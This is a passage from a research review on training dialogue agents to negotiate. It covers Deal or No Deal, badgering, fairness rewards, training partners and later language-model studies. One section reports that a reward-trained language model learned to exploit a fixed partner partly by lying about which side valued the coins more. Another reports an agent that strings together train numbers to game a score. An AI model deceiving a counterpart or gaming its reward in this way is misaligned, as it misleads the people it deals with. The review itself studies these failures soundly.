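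A supervised start can also be too narrow. Zhao and colleagues included a term in supervised training that kept the choice of values from becoming too certain. Removing it lowered the agent's final score on Deal or No Deal from 7.27 to 4.23. They explain that without the term, the agent began reinforcement learning with too little variety to explore enough.

A second task, answering customers' questions about trains, hotels and similar services, separates bad language from bad bargaining even more clearly. Instead of talking to a simulated partner, the model wrote a reply at each point in a recorded conversation, which continued unchanged whatever the model wrote. A word-by-word model trained on reward alone raised its success rate from 61% to 79%, but its perplexity rose from 4.0 to 17.1. It learned to string together train numbers and dates, which earned a high score. A score that ignores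 wording can therefore produce degenerate language even without a partner that gives in.

Zhao and colleagues also tried one supervised update for every hundred reward updates on this task. The language improved, but the final reward was lower. Their agent with learned codes matched the 79% success rate at a perplexity of 5.2, without mixing supervised updates into the reward training.

According to He and colleagues, developers can't easily control the strategy through learned codes, but they can attach a rule like splitting the difference to a readable act such as counter(price=245).

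Researchers who test language models on the price task still use hand-written lists of acts. *Planning Like Human* (2024) gives the buyer 11 bargaining acts and trains first on annotated human dialogues, then through self-play. *METRO* (2026) has a language model choose from 11 acts, including greeting, proposing a first price and disagreeing, before it writes the buyer's message.

The simulated partners have changed more. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, the prompts let an agent end the talks without a deal, which makes insisting riskier if the model uses that option. The seller's prompt in *UP-NRPA* (2026) assigns a persona, lists ways to resist, such as counter-arguments and appeals to sympathy, and tells the model to vary its wording, but it lets the model change its target price during the conversation.

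## Stanford's test of poor training data, 2021

The dialogue-act agents built by He and colleagues stayed grammatical but still refused to compromise. Another Stanford group, Kwon and colleagues, attributed much of this kind of behaviour to the recorded dialogues. To test this, they deliberately made the human data worse and trained agents on it by imitation, reinforcement learning or a mixture of the two. All the agents negotiated in dialogue acts, so degenerate language couldn't affect the results.

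### A dataset with little variety

Crowdworkers may not bargain as people do elsewhere. They save time by keeping negotiations short and easy, and they deal anonymously with people they will never meet again. Kwon and colleagues worry that a dataset collected this way contains too few examples of people holding out for better terms.

The Stanford researchers' version of Deal or No Deal has five acts: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. Propose and insist also specify how to divide the items. For the poor dataset, the researchers kept only dialogues in which fewer than half of the acts were unique. For example, a dialogue with eight acts but only three different ones would qualify.

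The poor dataset contained many more examples of agreeing than the full one. Kwon and colleagues say that less varied dialogues tended to be shorter, although their summary statistics show similar lengths in both datasets. The share of Pareto-optimal deals was also similar, so the poor dataset lacked variety more than good deals. Filtering left it with fewer dialogues, which may explain some of the results too.

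The reinforcement learning agents trained against Bob, an imitation model that had learned from the poor dataset. In the simulated tests, every agent instead faced what Kwon and colleagues call the expert, an imitation model that had learned from the full dataset.

### What each kind of training produced

The table compares the agents over 20 random seeds, meaning 20 training runs with different random choices. The last row is the group's own method, described later.

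| Training | Advantage | Agreement rate and Pareto-optimality | Highest possible joint score | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | low | high | 7% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | highest | lowest | 3% | 4% |
| Interleaved | low | high | 6% | 7% |
| Targeted data acquisition | high | higher than reinforcement learning alone | 4% | 5% |

The imitation agent agreed readily, and its partner came out ahead. The agent trained by reinforcement learning proposed unfair deals and kept repeating them, which gave it the largest lead over its partner but also caused the most failed negotiations.

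Interleaving raised the agreement rate again but also made the agent passive again. Its behaviour changed less from its starting point than that of any other agent trained with reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the supervised updates, each of which retrained the agent on examples in which people had gained little advantage. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the interleaved agent stayed so demanding that it failed to reach agreement in about a third of its negotiations with people. Their agent produced words and learned from the full dataset, and either difference could explain the result.

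The percentages in the last two columns come closer to measuring cooperation than Pareto-optimality does. The agents rank in the same order, but all the percentages are low. Even the imitation agent reached equal scores in only 8% of negotiations, so none of the four methods usually produced an even split.

Kwon and colleagues also measured novelty, which is 1 minus the average probability that the partner's model assigns to the agent's acts. Novelty rose during reinforcement learning and rose further with the group's own method. They believe new behaviour helps an agent combine self-interest with compromise. But novelty alone can't be enough, because badgering is also novel to a partner that has rarely seen it.

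### The badgering transcript

The clearest example of badgering comes from the scenario with one book, three hats and one ball. Alice values the ball most and Bob values the hats most. The expert plays Bob, and each version of Alice has finished training.

| Alice's training | Alice's demands | Bob's replies | Alice's score–Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | three hats and the ball, then everything, eight times | book and two hats, every time | 0–0 |
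| Interleaved | book and ball | agrees at once | 7–6 |
| Targeted data acquisition | book, one hat and the ball, then a second hat as well | book and two hats, then agrees | 9–2 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone opened with a demand worth 7 points to it and 3 to Bob. Bob made a counter-offer that would have given the agent 5 points, but the agent raised its demand to the whole pool and never changed it again. Their final entries didn't match, and both scored zero.

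Bob also repeated himself, making the same offer nine times. He never used the acts for disagreeing or ending the talks, which were meant to discourage badgering. Counting repeated proposals would therefore make both sides look equally stubborn, but Alice's proposal left Bob with nothing, while Bob's would have split the points 5 to 7.

When trained with targeted data acquisition, Alice also raised its demand after Bob's counter-offer, but it left him one hat, and he accepted 2 points after asking for 7. The 9-to-2 deal still counts as Pareto-optimal.

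The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone looks better in a second printed scenario. The pool holds three books, three hats and a ball. Alice values each book and each hat at 1 point and the ball at 4, while Bob values each book at 1, the hats at nothing and the ball at 7. Playing Alice, the agent asked for the books and the ball, but when Bob asked for only the ball, it agreed and got 6 points to his 7. The interleaved agent reached the same result after three proposals. The agent trained by targeted data acquisition bargained longer and got 5 points to Bob's 7, because the final deal gave Bob a hat he did not value.

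### How often to return to the human data

Kwon and colleagues varied $n$, the number of reinforcement learning negotiations between rounds of supervised training. They tested $n$ values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 4,085, with 4,086 reinforcement learning negotiations in total. Lewis and colleagues' schedule corresponds to $n=4$, while $n=4{,}085$ gives a single supervised round near the end.

The mixtures' results fell roughly between those of imitation learning alone and reinforcement learning alone. No schedule produced an agent that was clearly both assertive and cooperative. The group's method had a higher advantage than almost all of the interleaved agents, but a higher agreement rate and Pareto-optimality than only some of them. The interleaved agents that were more Pareto-optimal than the group's method had a poor advantage.

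Changing the interval can't add the examples of disagreement that the dialogues lack.

### Targeted data acquisition

Targeted data acquisition changes the partner during training. It looks for moves that Bob doesn't know how to answer and gives him examples of better replies. One cycle works as follows:

1. Alice negotiates with Bob and learns from its score, as in the standard method.
2. Bob's network calculates how likely each of Alice's acts was. The score for the whole negotiation depends only on the least likely one.
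3. The program selects the 500 negotiations with the least likely acts.
4. The expert takes Bob's place in each of these, with Bob's values and the conversation so far, and finishes the negotiation with Alice.
5. The program adds the 500 new dialogues to the training data and retrains Bob on the enlarged dataset by imitation.
6. Alice continues reinforcement learning against the new Bob.

The score in the second step is

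$$s = \min_{x_t \in X^A}\; \log p_{\text{Bob}}(x_t \mid x_{0..t-1}, g)$$

where $X^A$ is the set of Alice's acts, $x_{0..t-1}$ is the conversation before the act, and $g$ is Alice's list of items and values. Suppose Bob's network gives three of Alice's acts probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01. The score is $\log 0.01$, or about −4.6. If all three acts had a probability of 0.2, the score would be −1.6. The first negotiation is the more novel one, even though two of its three acts were routine. Taking the minimum means that a long, ordinary exchange can't hide one strange demand.

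The expert's replies should teach Bob to refuse or leave when Alice badgers, so that badgering stops earning points, and to accept when Alice finds a good trade. The expert influences Alice only through Bob. When Kwon and colleagues also trained Alice directly on the expert's dialogues, Alice compromised more and had a lower advantage. Both versions had a higher advantage than the interleaved agent and reached more Pareto-optimal deals than reinforcement learning alone.

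Bob's deals were Pareto-optimal more often than the original imitation model's until the fourth of five training epochs, then less often. As Bob learned, fewer of Alice's acts were unexpected, so the expert took over less of each conversation and its dialogues added less to Bob's training.

Kwon and colleagues intend the expert to be one or more people, who need no special negotiating skill. They estimate that one annotation takes less than a minute, so 50 people doing ten each could complete 500 in about ten minutes. In the experiments, however, the expert was the imitation model trained on the full dataset.

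This choice probably helped their method in the simulated tests. The expert supplied Bob's new replies and then served as the test partner, so Alice had practised against a partner increasingly like the one in the test. The competing agents had neither this practice nor the extra variety of the full dataset. Tests with people are a better check because no agent had trained against people.

The expert is also limited by its data, so Bob can learn only as much resistance as the recorded negotiations contain. Chawla and colleagues instead gave the training partner different personalities.

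### What 101 people did and thought

Kwon and colleagues recruited 101 people in the United States through Prolific, a research recruitment website. After a quiz on the rules and a practice round, each person negotiated with five agents in random order: the group's own agent, the expert and three agents trained by the other methods. The whole study, including a survey after every negotiation, took each person only 6 to 10 minutes and paid $9.50 an hour.

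Every agent scored lower on average than its human partners. For most of the agents, Kwon and colleagues attribute this to initial training on the poor dataset, but the expert agent also scored lower than its partners, even though it had learned from the full dataset. The researchers conclude that people are more aggressive on average than the dataset suggests. If so, filtering the data worsened a bias that the full dataset already had.

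The agents' relative results were similar to those in simulation. The agent trained by targeted data acquisition had a higher advantage than the interleaved agent and reached more Pareto-optimal deals than the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, which did well on advantage but reached fewer agreements.

The printed dialogues show how easily the interleaved agent gave in, and also the mistakes the other agents made. In one scenario, the two sides had to divide two books, three hats and a ball, and the hats were worth nothing to the agent. The interleaved agent first asked for both books and the ball, which would have given it 10 points. The person demanded everything, and the agent agreed, so it lost 0 to 10. The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone won 10 to 4, and the one trained by targeted data acquisition won 8 to 6. Each of these two kept a hat that would have given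 the person 2 more points.

In another scenario, with four books, a hat and a ball, the person cared only about the hat and the ball, and Alice mostly wanted the books. They could have made a deal worth 8 points to Alice and 10 to the person, but only the agent trained by targeted data acquisition reached it. The interleaved agent asked for three books and the ball, and when the person insisted on the hat and the ball, it made its final selection without a deal. An agent that is too willing to agree on average can evidently still reject an excellent offer. The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone got one book, the hat and the ball for 4 points, and the person accepted this deal despite scoring none.

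Participants rated the agents on five-point scales, and their ratings didn't match the agents' scores. They judged the interleaved agent and the agent trained by targeted data acquisition to be the fairest and most effective, and they preferred those two to represent them in a similar negotiation. The interleaved agent also received the highest rating as an expert negotiator, although it had a lower advantage than the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone.

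People knew their own results but not Alice's private values, so they couldn't tell how many points it had won. A rating of "effective" may mainly mean that the conversation went smoothly. Even so, someone choosing a representative might reasonably value a negotiator who doesn't drive the other side away.

The ratings were also inconsistent. Participants found the agent trained by targeted data acquisition effective but not especially expert, and rated it the biggest pushover. They considered it the least novel of the three agents they rated, although it was the most novel by the calculated measure. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more reliable ways to evaluate such agents. Researchers can use a survey to learn whether people liked dealing with an agent, but they still need to measure the agent's score and agreement rate.

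### Starting from random weights

Kwon and colleagues also started Alice and Bob with random weights and no dialogues. With reinforcement learning alone, Alice barely changed. Its advantage stayed negative because it proposed deals that were bad for itself, which its partner readily accepted. This raised its agreement rate and Pareto-optimality, so an agent that had learned almost nothing would have looked cooperative on those two measures.

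With targeted data acquisition, Alice learned to make proposals more favorable to itself, and its dialogues with Bob grew to an average length of 12, compared with 5.9 under reinforcement learning alone. Kwon and colleagues describe this as learning to negotiate from scratch. The learning agents started without data, but the expert had been trained on the full set of human negotiations and passed on what it had learned through Bob, so the run shows that human data can influence an agent through its partner alone.

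It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning without human data than Cao and colleagues' experiment, which had no expert.

Random starting weights also gave Kwon and colleagues a way to compare rules for choosing which negotiations the expert should finish. Over ten seeds, they tried four:

- **Likelihood** picks the negotiations with Alice's least likely acts, as in the main experiments.
- **Entropy** picks those in which Bob's predictions were most spread out over the possible acts.
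- **Margin** picks those in which Bob's two likeliest predictions were closest together.
- **Random** picks negotiations without looking at them.

Likelihood gave the highest advantage and novelty. It is the only one of the four that selects acts to which Bob assigned a low probability, whereas entropy and margin select moments when Bob's prediction of what would come next was uncertain.

### Better data removed the benefit of novelty

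When the agents started from better data, the result changed, and choosing 500 negotiations at random worked better than choosing the most novel ones. Kwon and colleagues found this with both of the more varied datasets they made by raising the limit on unique acts from 50% to 65% and 78%. Agents trained on these datasets started out much more like the expert.

They suggest that once Bob resembles the expert, the acts that still surprise him are more often bad moves than useful discoveries. As evidence, they cite the average advantage in the dialogues the expert finished during the first epoch.

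| Limit on unique acts | Average advantage in the expert's dialogues |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2.24 |
| 65% | −1.12 |
| 78% | −0.94 |

Kwon and colleagues read these numbers as a sign that the better datasets led to more dialogues that weren't Pareto-optimal, but advantage doesn't measure Pareto-optimality. If advantage here means Alice's score minus the expert's, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the expert beat Alice by 2.24 points with the poorest data and by less than one with the best. That supports a simpler explanation, that Bob had less to learn from the expert's replies when the data was better.

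A designer who already has varied dialogues may not need to search for surprising ones. The experiment can't show how a human expert would change this, because the simulated expert drew only on the full dataset. A person might have good answers to moves the dataset didn't cover.

More recent systems use language models to sort good examples from bad ones. *METRO* uses a model to judge from the other person's reaction whether each recorded message worked. It turns the failures into warnings about what to avoid in similar situations, then gives these lessons to a language model as instructions, without reinforcement learning. On the Craigslist price task, it succeeded in 57.5% of simulated negotiations, compared with 49.5% for the next best method. With people, the rates were closer, at 48.3% and 46.7%.

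### Adding Pareto-optimality to the reward

Since reinforcement learning had produced too few Pareto-optimal deals, Kwon and colleagues tried rewarding such deals directly, with a bonus of 1. Alice's score still counted for up to 10 points, so they also tried dividing it by 10, which made the bonus equal to a perfect score.

With the bonus, the agents reached more agreements, but a smaller share of their deals was Pareto-optimal. Kwon and colleagues suspect that an all-or-nothing bonus gives the algorithm too little guidance, because a deal that comes close earns no more than one that is far off.

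The bonus also doesn't distinguish compromise from greed. In the scenario from the transcript, Alice can demand everything or offer to take the book and the ball. Both deals are Pareto-optimal, so both earn the bonus. If Bob always accepts the book-and-ball offer, Alice gets a higher reward on average by demanding everything, as long as he accepts that demand more often than the rate in the last column.

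| Reward | Everything | Book and ball | Acceptance rate above which greed pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Own score plus bonus | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Own score divided by 10, plus bonus | 2 | 1.7 | 85% |

The bonus widens the gap in reward between a modest deal and no deal, which fits the rise in agreement. But greed is still the better choice when the partner nearly always gives in. Other researchers have added fairness terms that depend directly on the partner's score, while this bonus depends on it only indirectly.

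### Rewarding a style of bargaining

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaced the points in the reward with a judgement about Alice's style. The user supplies three example negotiations, says whether Alice showed the desired style in each, and briefly explains why. After each training negotiation, the language model GPT-3 compares the new outcome with these examples to assess whether Alice showed that style. She receives a reward of 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Bob remains a fixed partner.

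The test covered four negotiating styles. A versatile agent never makes the same proposal twice, and a stubborn agent keeps repeating one. A competitive agent scores more than Bob, and a push-over scores less.

| Style | Advantage | Share of Alice's messages that were unique | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
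| Stubborn | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The competitive agent had a higher average advantage than the stubborn one, repeated itself less, and reached more agreements. Repeating a demand therefore wasn't the best way to beat even a fixed partner, although the stubborn agent's results varied widely. A reward can nearly eliminate literal repetition, as it did for the versatile agent. But that agent's style didn't require fair proposals, and we can't tell from tests against a fixed simulated partner whether people would have accepted its proposals.

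GPT-3's judgements matched the true definitions of the styles about 90% of the time in this game, compared with 50% for a small classifier trained on the same three examples. In a pilot study, ten users each chose a style. On average, they rated transcripts from an agent trained for that style 3.72 out of 5, and transcripts from an agent trained for the opposite style 1.56. Four users chose accommodating styles, such as polite or considerate, and four chose styles such as stubborn or ambitious, so people may differ in how firmly they want an agent to negotiate for them.

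## USC's change of reward and of training partner, 2023

Kwon and colleagues improved the training partner by giving it better replies to learn from. Chawla and colleagues, at the University of Southern California (USC), kept the original human dialogues and changed either the reward or the partner. All six of their agents start from the same imitation model, so any differences among them come from the second stage of training.

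Since about 80% of the recorded negotiations end in agreement, the imitation model rarely refuses a demand. Chawla and colleagues tried two ways to stop an agent from learning to exploit this. One was a reward that takes account of the partner's points, which makes a lopsided deal less valuable to the agent even when the partner would accept it. The other was a tougher training partner, which makes such a deal harder to get without changing its value.

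### A reward that depends on both scores

The new reward comes from economics. With $r_A$ as the agent's score and $r_B$ as the partner's, it is

$$U_A = r_A - a\,\max(0,\,r_B-r_A) - b\,\max(0,\,r_A-r_B)$$

The constant $a$ sets the charge for being behind, and $b$ sets the charge for being ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed the formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* to explain why people turn down money. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so a purely selfish person would accept any positive amount. In experiments, people often refused low offers, even with stakes worth about three months' income, and most proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum.

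Fehr and Schmidt assume that $a$ is at least as large as $b$, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep $b$ below 1, because at $b=1$ a person who is ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar to narrow the gap, which is hard to believe of anyone. At $b=0.5$, a person who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person.

Chawla and colleagues used two settings of $a$ and $b$. The selfish reward has $a=b=0$, which leaves only the agent's own score, and the fair reward has $a=b=0.75$. If the agent scores 8 and its partner scores 0, the fair reward is $8-0.75\times 8=2$. If both score 6, there is no gap, so the fair reward is 6.

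| Agent's score–partner's score | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 8 | 2 |
| 6–6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0–8 | 0 | −6 |
| 7–5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 7–9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The selfish reward is higher for an 8 to 0 deal than for a 6 to 6 deal, while the fair reward is higher for the even split. This holds even if the partner accepts everything, so the fair reward can discourage greed against the imitation model. Kwon and colleagues' bonus for Pareto-optimal deals could not reliably do this. The fair reward also discourages the agent from giving everything away, because a deal that leaves the agent with less than three-sevenths of its partner's score earns a negative reward, which is worse than no deal.

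But the fair reward can give an agent no reason to hand over items that are worthless to it, as the 7–5 and 7–9 rows show. In one negotiation with a person, a fair agent ended up with two hats that were worth nothing to it and 2 points each to the person. The deal scored 7 to 5, and handing over the hats would have made it 7 to 9 without lowering the agent's score. The fair reward is the same for both deals because the gap is 2 points either way. If the scores had already been equal, giving the person anything more would have lowered the agent's reward.

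### Six agents from one imitation model

The training had three stages:

1. A network learned to imitate the human dialogues.
2. Two copies of it trained against the imitation model, one on the selfish reward and one on the fair reward. The selfish one is the standard agent, which Chawla and colleagues treat as equivalent to Lewis and colleagues' agent.
3. Four more copies of the imitation model trained against the agents from stage 2, which no longer changed. Two of these copies had the selfish reward and two had the fair reward, and each reward was paired with both partners.

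The uncompromising partner in the third stage is therefore the standard agent. A dialogue counts as a walkaway when it reaches 20 utterances. This limit matters little when the partner soon agrees, but if the partner refuses to compromise, an agent that also holds out is likely to get nothing.

Chawla and colleagues then collected between 90 and 103 conversations with people for each agent. They recruited native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, and each person took part only once. Participants earned $12 an hour and entered a lottery that gave them better odds for better performance and more effort. They could walk away after a single turn.

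| Reward | Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Joint points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

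The selfish agent that trained against the selfish partner had about half as many walkaways as the standard agent. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it learned to give in from the outcomes of training negotiations in which neither side did. The selfish agent that trained against a fair partner supports this explanation. Its partner yielded easily, and the agent later had the most walkaways with people.

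With the fair reward, the choice of partner made no significant difference to walkaways.

### What the claim of superiority rests on

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the hard-trained agent performed better than the other five, but not because of its own score, since they found no significant differences between the points the six agents earned for themselves. The hard-trained agent averaged 0.32 points more than the standard agent, and the standard errors of the two averages were 0.28 and 0.39.

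The clearest gain was in the human scores, which averaged 6.18 points against the hard-trained agent and 4.70 against the standard one. This 1.48-point gap makes up more than four-fifths of the difference in joint points. In an analysis of the human scores across all six agents, the effect of the training partner depended on the reward (p = 0.005).

The walkaway percentages are based on small counts, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Negotiations failed in 10 of 103 cases for the hard-trained agent, 19 of 96 for the standard agent and 22 of 90 for the selfish agent with the fair partner. The three rates differ significantly as a group (p = 0.02), but those of the hard-trained and standard agents differ by only about two standard errors.

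The evidence that the hard-trained agent is better overall is weaker still when it is compared with the fair agents. Its joint points were slightly higher, but by less than the uncertainty in the averages, and it had more walkaways. Its completed deals were worth more, averaging 13.39 joint points, compared with between 12.01 and 12.67 for the fair agents. This may be partly because the fair reward gives the same score to a 7 to 5 outcome as to a 7 to 9 outcome.

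So the hard-trained agent improved on the standard one mainly by leaving people better off, without measurably reducing its own points. A user who cares only about their own points has little evidence for choosing it over a fair agent.

When they reached a deal, selfish agents got better terms than fair agents, averaging 6.79 points to 6.28. This difference is significant, but it disappears when walkaways count as zero.

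In nearly 30% of the conversations, the person and the agent entered different final deals, and the researchers corrected most of these by hand. Under the original rules, both sides would have scored zero, so the results aren't directly comparable with Lewis and colleagues'. Each row of the table also describes a single trained agent, so the standard errors reflect differences between conversations but not between training runs.

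### Insistence before and after

In one conversation, the standard agent and a person had to divide two books, two hats and three balls. The agent asked for the hats and books, which would have given it 10 points and the person 6. The person asked for the books instead and offered the rest, which would have given each of them 4 points. The agent then demanded the balls and books, worth 6 points to it and nothing to the person, and the person walked away. Both sides had missed the agent's first proposal, which was better for both than either later one, so greed doesn't fully explain the failure.

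The hard-trained agent could still hold out for more. In another conversation, a person offered it all four hats and wanted to keep the book and two balls, which would have given the agent 8 points and the person 10. The agent asked for the hats and the book, although the book was worth nothing to it. When the person offered the hats and a ball, it refused and then asked for the hats and at least one ball. The person agreed, and the result was 9 to 7, so the agent gained 1 point by holding out and the person lost 3.

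The agent could also concede well. A third person valued only the book, at 10 points. The agent had wanted the book too, but gave it up for the ball and two of the three hats. The agent scored 7 points and the person scored 10.

### Deadlock between stubborn agents

Chawla and colleagues also ran 388 negotiations between each pair of agents. The table shows five of the pairings. "Fair" is the fair agent trained against the imitation model. Each agreement rate is the average score over all negotiations divided by the average over agreed deals.

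| Pair | Average scores | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and standard | 1.1–1.1 | 17% |
| Standard and hard-trained | 5.9–5.7 | 81% |
| Hard-trained and hard-trained | 5.9–5.9 | 81% |
| Standard and fair | 8.7–4.7 | 99% |
| Hard-trained and fair | 6.9–6.9 | 98% |

Two standard agents failed to agree in more than 80% of negotiations. In a printed example, they had to divide a book, two hats and two balls. Alice valued the hats most and Bob valued the balls most. Each could have taken its favourite items for 6 points, and they would then only have had to settle who got the book, which was worth 2 points to either. Instead, they argued over the book until they ran out of turns. At one point Bob offered Alice everything except the book, which was exactly what Alice had asked for in its opening message.

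The hard-trained agent avoided most deadlocks but won fewer points than the standard agent from a compliant partner. Against the fair agent, the standard agent averaged 8.7 points and the hard-trained agent 6.9.

Across all six partners, the hard-trained agent averaged 6.2 points, compared with 5.4 for the standard agent. A fair agent trained against another fair agent also averaged 6.2, but its results varied more from partner to partner. Its lowest average against any partner was 4.6, compared with 5.5 for the hard-trained agent.

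### What people thought of the agents

After negotiating, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, both from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Selfish, trained against fair | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Hard-trained | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| The three fair agents | 4.2–4.3 | 3.8–3.9 |

Participants scored at least as many points against the hard-trained agent as against the fair ones, but they preferred the fair ones. The amount of haggling may have influenced them, since conversations with the fair agents averaged fewer than five utterances, compared with 6.3 for the hard-trained agent and 8.7 for the standard one. Participants had also taken a test of whether they tended to be cooperative or self-interested, but the agents' performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

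### The attempt to train against varied partners

An ideal negotiator would hold out against a partner who yields and compromise with one who doesn't. Each of the six agents met only one partner in training, so none had much chance to learn the difference. Chawla and colleagues tried to train an agent against several partner personalities, but training became unstable when the partner changed. They suggest that Deal or No Deal conversations are too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it is facing.

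A designer could also provide variety with partners that are no longer learning, by training several agents, freezing them all and drawing one at random for each dialogue. The agent being trained would still have to recognise its partner from a few messages.

### Later rewards that count both scores

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) rewarded language models playing Deal or No Deal with $r_A+\lambda r_B$, where $r_A$ is the agent's own score and $r_B$ is its partner's. The reward is the agent's own score when $\lambda$ is 0, the sum of the two scores when $\lambda$ is 1, and the agent's lead over its partner when $\lambda$ is −1. In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the model then learned to imitate the dialogues with above-average rewards.

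With the selfish reward, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 at its best, and the agreement rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5% after ten rounds. Nearly all the improvement came from reaching more deals. Before training, the model often invented items or broke the rules, so its main problem was not the standard agent's stubbornness.

With the summed reward, the joint score with people rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6, but only 38% of games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. Models rewarded for their lead over the partner routinely failed to reach agreements with people in preliminary tests. That reward is zero for both a walkaway and an even split, so the model has no incentive to accept an even split over walking away.

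Liao and colleagues also started with supervised training on 300 successful human dialogues, which raised the selfish model's score with people from 0.7 to 4.8. Two rounds of self-play raised it to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

A summed reward encourages generosity but gives an agent no reason to protect itself. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game in which two models repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, one model values a coin at 10 points and the other at 1, and neither knows at first which it is. They exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Neither model can walk away, but either can retaliate in later rounds.

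The table shows the average points per round for Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Pair | Average points |
|---|---|
| Selfish reward, both | 27.5 each |
| Summed reward, both | 49.9 each |
| Summed reward against selfish reward | 17.5–50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, both | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against selfish reward | 26.2–30.0 |

Advantage Alignment keeps the selfish reward but changes the update. Training also reinforces moves that help the model's partner when the model has recently done better than expected (a positive "advantage" in policy-gradient terms), and discourages them when it has done worse. The trained model cooperates with partners that cooperate and punishes those that don't.

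A model trained with Advantage Alignment can also teach its partner to compromise. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish learner against a fixed copy of the larger model GPT-OSS-120B, and it learned to exploit that model, sometimes by misstating which of them valued the coins more. When the partner was a fixed Advantage Alignment model instead, the selfish learner began to cooperate. This agrees with Chawla and colleagues' finding that a partner's resistance can teach a selfish agent to concede, although the Advantage Alignment partner also returns favours.

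### Later work on several partners

Piche and colleagues also tested a simple population of partners, in which the model sometimes played against its own earlier versions. They used a related game with hats, books and balls, where the models had access to each other's values but could not exchange messages.

| Training method | Average points |
|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with earlier versions | 111.4 |
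| Advantage Alignment without earlier versions | 82.7 |
| Earlier versions without Advantage Alignment | 83.5 |

Two models that always claim everything score 82.5 each, so both shortened methods ended in greedy play. Variety helped only when the training also favoured reciprocity. In the coin game, removing the earlier versions made almost no difference. Even with the full method, two of the eight training runs became greedy.

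*EpiAgent* (2026) instead creates variety with three personas that encourage different negotiating styles in a bargaining game, and it tests each agent against five opponents.

Many language-model negotiators still train against one fixed partner. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes sellers trained against a frozen buyer, rewarded for their own score and penalized for failing to reach a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also uses a single fixed opponent. It proposes using a population of models, or earlier versions of the agent, to find out whether the agent has learned to bargain or only to exploit that opponent.

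## Language models with a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, 2026

The 2017 agents learned both English and bargaining from the same few thousand dialogues. A modern language model already writes fluent English, so supervised training on negotiations mainly changes how it bargains. Two studies from 2026 used this kind of training before reinforcement learning, and in both, the training examples seem to have come from other language models.

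### Who wrote the examples

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with itself and trained smaller models on the transcripts. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) call their supervised stage "distillation", the usual term for training one model on another's output. They don't name the model that produced the output for this stage, but GPT-5.2 wrote the examples for a related experiment in the same paper.

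Crowdworkers wrote the human Deal or No Deal dialogues in a hurry, and the agents that imitated them agreed too easily. Examples generated by a model reflect that model's habits instead. The two studies are therefore good evidence about imitation before reinforcement learning, but weak evidence about how human dialogues would affect a language model.

There is less recent work with human examples. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), supervised training on messages from human Diplomacy negotiations brought the models' mix of eight negotiation tactics closer to people's, most of all for the model that had differed most. This result measures resemblance to people, which doesn't necessarily lead to better deals. Training on Liao and colleagues' 300 human dialogues raised a language model's score with people, but part of the gain probably came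 just from learning the rules.

### SocialRL: one small model, six tasks

Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted agents that represent their users more firmly than an ordinary assistant, which tends to reveal its user's budget and give way at the first refusal. Their method, SocialRL, starts from a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and trains a separate copy for each task. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

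| Task | What the two sides negotiate | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| CaSiNo | food, water and firewood for a camping trip | 0.476 | 0.503 |
| Craigslist | price of a second-hand item | 0.318 | 0.583 |
| Job Interview | salary, holiday, position, workplace and company | 0.479 | 0.594 |
| Calendar | time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 |
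| Marketplace | price, with a private limit on each side | 0.174 | 0.838 |

The trained copies averaged 0.619, close to GPT-4.1 at 0.625 and below GPT-5.5 at 0.708. Only the copies for the two price tasks, Craigslist and Marketplace, had a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, while the other four started with reinforcement learning.

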